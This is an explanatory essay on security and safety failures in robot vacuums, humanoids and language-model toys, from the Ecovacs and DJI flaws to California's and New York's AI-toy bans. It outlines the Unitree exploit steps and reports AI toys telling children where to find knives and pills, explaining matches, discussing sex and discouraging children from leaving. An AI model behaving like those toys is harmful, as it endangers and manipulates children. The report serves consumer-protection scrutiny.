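A robot vacuum cleaner can carry a camera from room to room, a humanoid can open doors, and a toy with a language model can hold long private conversations with a small child. When an attacker or a faulty model controls one of these devices, it can do more harm inside a home than a hijacked video recorder could. The makers of these devices compete on price, as camera makers did, and some have repeated the camera makers' mistakes.

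### The Ecovacs intrusions of 2024

On 24 May 2024, a stranger took over a robot vacuum cleaner belonging to Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, and shouted racial slurs through its speaker. The same day, someone used another robot to chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles. Five days later, someone shouted slurs through a third robot at its owner in El Paso. All three were Deebot X2s made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, according to *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024), a report by Australia's ABC News. Swenson's robot had a camera, and he had kept it on the same floor as the bathroom where his children showered. Android Authority reports that it is unclear how many robots the intruders reached.

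The researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had reported one weakness to Ecovacs and then described it at a hacking conference in December 2023, according to the AI Incident Database. Owners had to type a four-digit PIN into the phone app before they could watch the video or steer the robot. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* explains that the app checked the PIN but the robot and the company's server did not. Anyone who could send commands without the normal app could therefore skip it.

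Ecovacs attributed the attack on Swenson's robot to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites (OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025) summarises the case). The two explanations are compatible. A stolen password may have let the intruder into Swenson's account, but a server-checked PIN should still have blocked access to the camera and controls.

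Giese had also found a way to take over Ecovacs robots by Bluetooth from up to 140 metres away. In *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*, a reporter who admits to knowing nothing about hacking uses it to hack a robot from four floors up, with the owner's permission and Giese's help. The attacker has to be fairly close, so this method probably doesn't explain intrusions in three distant cities.

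Ecovacs had at least five months between the researchers' warning and the intrusions. It later said it had resolved the PIN problem and promised a further update, but many owners heard nothing from the company about the flaws, according to PC Gamer. Those owners may not have known to take precautions such as keeping the robot out of the bathroom.

### The DJI Romo and 7,000 other people's homes

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then found that he could reach thousands of other people's robots (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

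According to DroneXL (2026), each Romo sends its messages to a central server, and the owner's app collects them from there. The app identifies itself with a token, a long code that works like a password. DJI's server checked that Azdoufal's token was valid but not which robot it belonged to, so he could get the messages from every Romo. His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. From Barcelona, he could pick out one robot by its serial number, see that its battery was at 80% and produce an accurate floor plan of the home it was cleaning.

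The researcher could also watch live video and listen through the robots' microphones. Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide* puts the number of exposed robots at 6,700 to 7,000, in about 24 countries. DJI said it had always encrypted the connection between robot and server. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it couldn't help here because the server itself was sending messages to the wrong customer.

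DJI says it identified the problem in late January and fixed it on its servers in early February. Even allowing for these being DJI's own dates, the fix was much faster than Ecovacs's. Owners did not have to install anything.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for this flaw. DJI is the world's largest maker of consumer drones and has run online services for years. Adding the missing check would have cost very little, and a tester with two robots and two accounts could have discovered the omission. The economic argument still explains part of the case, since shoppers could not have told a Romo with the check from one without it. But paying more or choosing a familiar brand would not have protected them.

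Azdoufal had an AI assistant's help in analysing DJI's authorisation system, DroneDJ (2026) reports, so finding such a flaw now takes less specialised skill.

### iRobot's bankruptcy

The American company iRobot made robot vacuum cleaners popular with its Roomba. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 14 December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese firm that made most of its robots and had lent it money. At the time, iRobot still had 42% of the American market for robot vacuums, according to Fortune (2025).

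Even a company with such a large market share can fail if rivals force prices down until each sale earns too little. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘It’s a cage match’*, iRobot's co-founder and former head, Colin Angle, blamed its decline mainly on Chinese competition and said that China's market favoured domestic products. iRobot was also hurt when Amazon, which had agreed to buy it, dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. If iRobot couldn't earn enough to survive with a famous brand and years of experience, a smaller maker will find it hard to pay for years of security updates out of the same thin margins.

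iRobot said that its app, updates and customer service would continue, a promise repeated on the bankruptcy case's official site, run by Stretto. In the worst case, a Roomba would lose its app and its connection to the company's servers but could still vacuum. That is a better way to fail than Humane's AI Pin, which stopped working almost entirely, and a robot that no longer connects to the internet is also harder to attack from a distance.

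Picea's takeover changed who controls the Roomba's software. An owner may have chosen a Roomba because an American company would handle the maps of the house, and could not have known that Picea, which manufactured the vacuums, would later own that company. Picea has built more than 20 million robot vacuums in China and Vietnam (WBUR, 2025). New Roomba models from those factories would now need an exemption from the American ban on foreign-made robots.

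### Unitree's robots and the shared key

The Chinese company Unitree sells humanoids and four-legged robots for much less than most rivals charge. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a method for taking over its Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

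The attack uses the Bluetooth connection through which an owner tells the robot which Wi-Fi network to join:

1. The attacker encrypts a message with a key that Unitree had written into the robots' software.
2. The robot accepts the word "unitree" as proof that the sender is allowed to connect.
3. The attacker sends Wi-Fi details that contain a hidden command.
4. The robot restarts its Wi-Fi and runs the command with full control of the system, as the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes.

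The shared key is a weakness similar to the default passwords that Mirai exploited nine years earlier. The hidden command resembles prompt injection, but it worked on ordinary software, and programmers have known for decades how to check such text before using it.

An infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range. That is a bigger danger in a laboratory or police department with several robots than in a home with one. Makris and Finisterre showed that the attack was possible, but not that criminals were using it.

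Red Hot Cyber reports that researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and that the company stopped replying in July. Like XiongMai, Unitree responded to publicity after private warnings had failed. On 29 September, nine days after publication, it acknowledged the problems and said that most repairs were complete and updates would follow soon.

A separate audit by the security company Alias Robotics found that the G1 sent data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying the user (Particle.news summarises the findings). The auditors also found that parts of the robot exchanged unencrypted messages and that one program did not check whether the server it was communicating with was genuine. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes how they demonstrated that the robot could be used for spying.

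The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* covers two more flaws, which a researcher disclosed on 27 August 2026. Both could give an attacker full control of a version of the G1, and one again started with Bluetooth. In July, Unitree had fixed a related fault in its check on whether an online account belonged to a particular robot's owner, the same kind of check that DJI's server had lacked. At the time of the disclosure, no software version was confirmed to fix the two flaws.

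### Home humanoids and their remote operators

Even without being hacked, a humanoid may let strangers see inside a home. In October 2025, the company 1X opened orders for NEO, a household humanoid, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first American deliveries for 2026. It said NEO would be able to open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself. For a chore NEO had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a staff member would see through the robot's cameras and control it remotely.

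When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried 1X's NEO before the launch, a person was controlling everything it did. Putting three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. 1X said owners would have to approve each session of human control, and could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the picture.

These are sensible protections, but they depend on the company's software and staff. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers who labelled pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba had shared some of the pictures online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in those homes had agreed to take part in a test, but they probably did not expect workers to share the pictures.

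Remote operators also cost money. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, one hour of help a day would cost $450 a month, nearly all of a $499 monthly fee. The maker therefore has a strong reason to replace operators with software, perhaps before the software is ready. Branwen's argument that people slow machines down was fairly weak for a family ordering detergent, but it is much stronger when the maker pays the person's wages. Until software replaces the operators, each session also gives the maker recordings for training the robot, so it has a reason to record as much as owners will allow.

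Software that replaced the operators would have to be very reliable. A robot that did 20 chores a day and succeeded at 95% of them would still fail about once a day, and somebody would have to notice and fix the problem.

### How a teddy bear rents a language model

In 2015, Mattel sold a talking doll called Hello Barbie. It sent a child's words to a server, which chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Mattel withdrew the doll after complaints about hacking and privacy, but the company had been able to read everything the doll might say before selling it.

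A toy with a language model composes new replies, and its maker doesn't need to own the model. A typical toy records the child and sends the recording to a server, where software turns the speech into text. The toy maker adds standing instructions, for example to act as a friendly bear and avoid adult subjects, and sends both to an AI company. Another program reads the model's written reply aloud. The AI company usually charges by the amount of text it processes. A small firm can therefore sell a talking bear without employing anyone who knows how to build or test a model.

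Suppose an AI toy replies to a child 100 times a day and each reply costs the maker a tenth of a cent. The maker then pays about $36 a year for a toy it has already sold. It can save money by choosing a cheaper model or by leaving out a second model that would check the replies. It can also charge a subscription, which earns more if the child stays attached to the toy.

In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) examined AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four, but the $97 Robot MINI couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. They asked the other three where to find dangerous things in the house.

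| Toy | Price | Language model | What it helped to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, a stuffed rocket by Curio | $99 | Unclear, though its privacy terms name OpenAI and Perplexity | Plastic bags |
| Miko 3, a small wheeled robot | $199 | Unclear | Plastic bags and matches, with the user's age set to five |
| Kumma, a teddy bear by FoloToy | $99 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, unless the owner chooses another | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |

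When the testers switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to strike a match, but said that matches were for grown-ups. Its conversations about sex are harder to excuse than its match instructions, because it talked at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not mentioned. The toys gave different answers to the same question at different times, so these results are only a sample.

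When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Miko sold a subscription for $14.99 a month, FoloToy was introducing one at $4.90 and Curio had announced one. A model told to be a best friend may discourage leaving without further instructions, so this doesn't prove that anyone designed the toys to keep children from leaving for the sake of revenue. But a maker with subscribers has little commercial reason to stop it.

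### Who answers for what the toy says

OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets toy makers put its models into products for children. When Murray and colleagues asked about this, OpenAI said its usage policies require companies that use its models to keep minors safe. It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. It was not clear whether toy makers have to use those tools. OpenAI's terms therefore make toy makers responsible, although they can't inspect or retrain the model.

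OpenAI can enforce these terms quickly. After the PIRG report, it suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear was back by December and, in a new PIRG test, no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks. The faults PIRG had tested for were gone within weeks, whereas XiongMai's recorders kept theirs for years. A supplier of an ongoing service can cut off a careless customer, which a supplier of circuit boards cannot do after delivering them.

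However, OpenAI acted only after a consumer group published its results, although it said it monitored its services. The instructions for striking a match had also come from a different company's model. A toy maker that loses one supplier can switch to another, or run an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

A parent deals only with the toy's brand, and the law also tends to hold the brand responsible. European product liability rules do this. California's law on companion chatbots, which covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship, holds the company that offers the chatbot to the public responsible. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). Owners of insecure cameras have no such right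 under the state's password law.

### Bondu's open console

In early 2026, two researchers found that they could read about 50,000 conversations between children and stuffed toys made by Bondu. The company's website for viewing the conversations accepted anyone who logged in with a Google account. The records included children's names, birth dates and family details, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*. Bondu closed the site quickly after learning of the problem, and said it had found no sign that anyone other than the researchers had exploited the flaw.

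Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) points out that Bondu had advertised 18 months of work on how safely its toy behaved, and that its safety claims did not mention security or privacy. The AI may have behaved perfectly in all of the exposed conversations, but it still made the leak worse, because children tell a toy that answers them much more than they would tell a camera.

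### Ordinary flaws outnumber AI failures

Most of these failures had nothing to do with how an AI model behaved.

| Case | What went wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, 2024 | Only the phone app checked the PIN | Ordinary security |
| Unitree, 2025 | Robots shared a key and ran commands hidden in Wi-Fi details | Ordinary security |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | The server did not check who owned which robot | Ordinary security |
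| Bondu, 2026 | Any Google account opened the conversation records | Ordinary security |
| Unitree, 2026 | The online service did not properly check ownership | Ordinary security |
| Kumma and Miko 3, 2025 | Language models gave children unsuitable answers | AI behaviour |

Six cases are too few to give a reliable ratio, and they reflect what researchers look for. A missing ownership check is easy to demonstrate, but a tester may need hours of conversation to discover that a toy bear will discuss sex. The software in a vacuum cleaner also has few chances to cause harm on its own, because it mainly decides where to clean. The share of AI failures will probably rise as robots take on more chores without an operator. Makers could have prevented most of the damage in these cases with checks that were standard long before language models.

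### American bans on AI toys

Lawmakers have concentrated on what the toys say. California's Senate voted 39–0 for a bill that became law in September 2026. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until January 2031. The ban covers products designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. Belsky (2026) reported in *When a toy becomes a friend* in December that the ban had not yet taken effect. California laws normally take effect on 1 January.

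New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on the sale of AI chatbot toys, such as talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, on 24 November 2026 (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). Hochul said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The ban starts 90 days after signing, in late February 2027, so shops can still sell the toys at Christmas 2026 (Slashdot, 2026, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*). A bill in Maryland failed, and members of Congress have introduced a federal one (Pluribus News, *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*).

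Supporters of temporary bans on AI chatbot toys want time to write proper rules. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*, the bill's sponsor says experts should study the effects on children before more harm occurs. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that a ban only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will face the same questions in 2031. It also objects that the California bill, which then applied to everyone under 18, would cover educational products that use play. Lawmakers later lowered the age to 16, but the ban could still cover a talking toy that teaches a six-year-old to read.

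Nobody has long-term evidence about children who grow up with these toys, so caution is reasonable, but a pause produces evidence only if somebody collects it. An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, provided for this by directing officials to study how toy makers protect against data breaches and whether the toys push users towards subscriptions.

California's ban would have kept Kumma, and probably Bondu's toy, out of shops, but it depends on whether a toy has a chatbot, not on how secure it is. A doll that answers from a script, as Hello Barbie did, remains legal even if its maker protects the recordings badly. A household humanoid that chats with children all day also remains legal, as long as its maker did not design or market it for play.

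Families in both states can keep the toys they already own. Those toys will still send children's conversations to their makers' servers, but the makers will have less money to keep the servers secure because they will lose sales in two of the largest American states.
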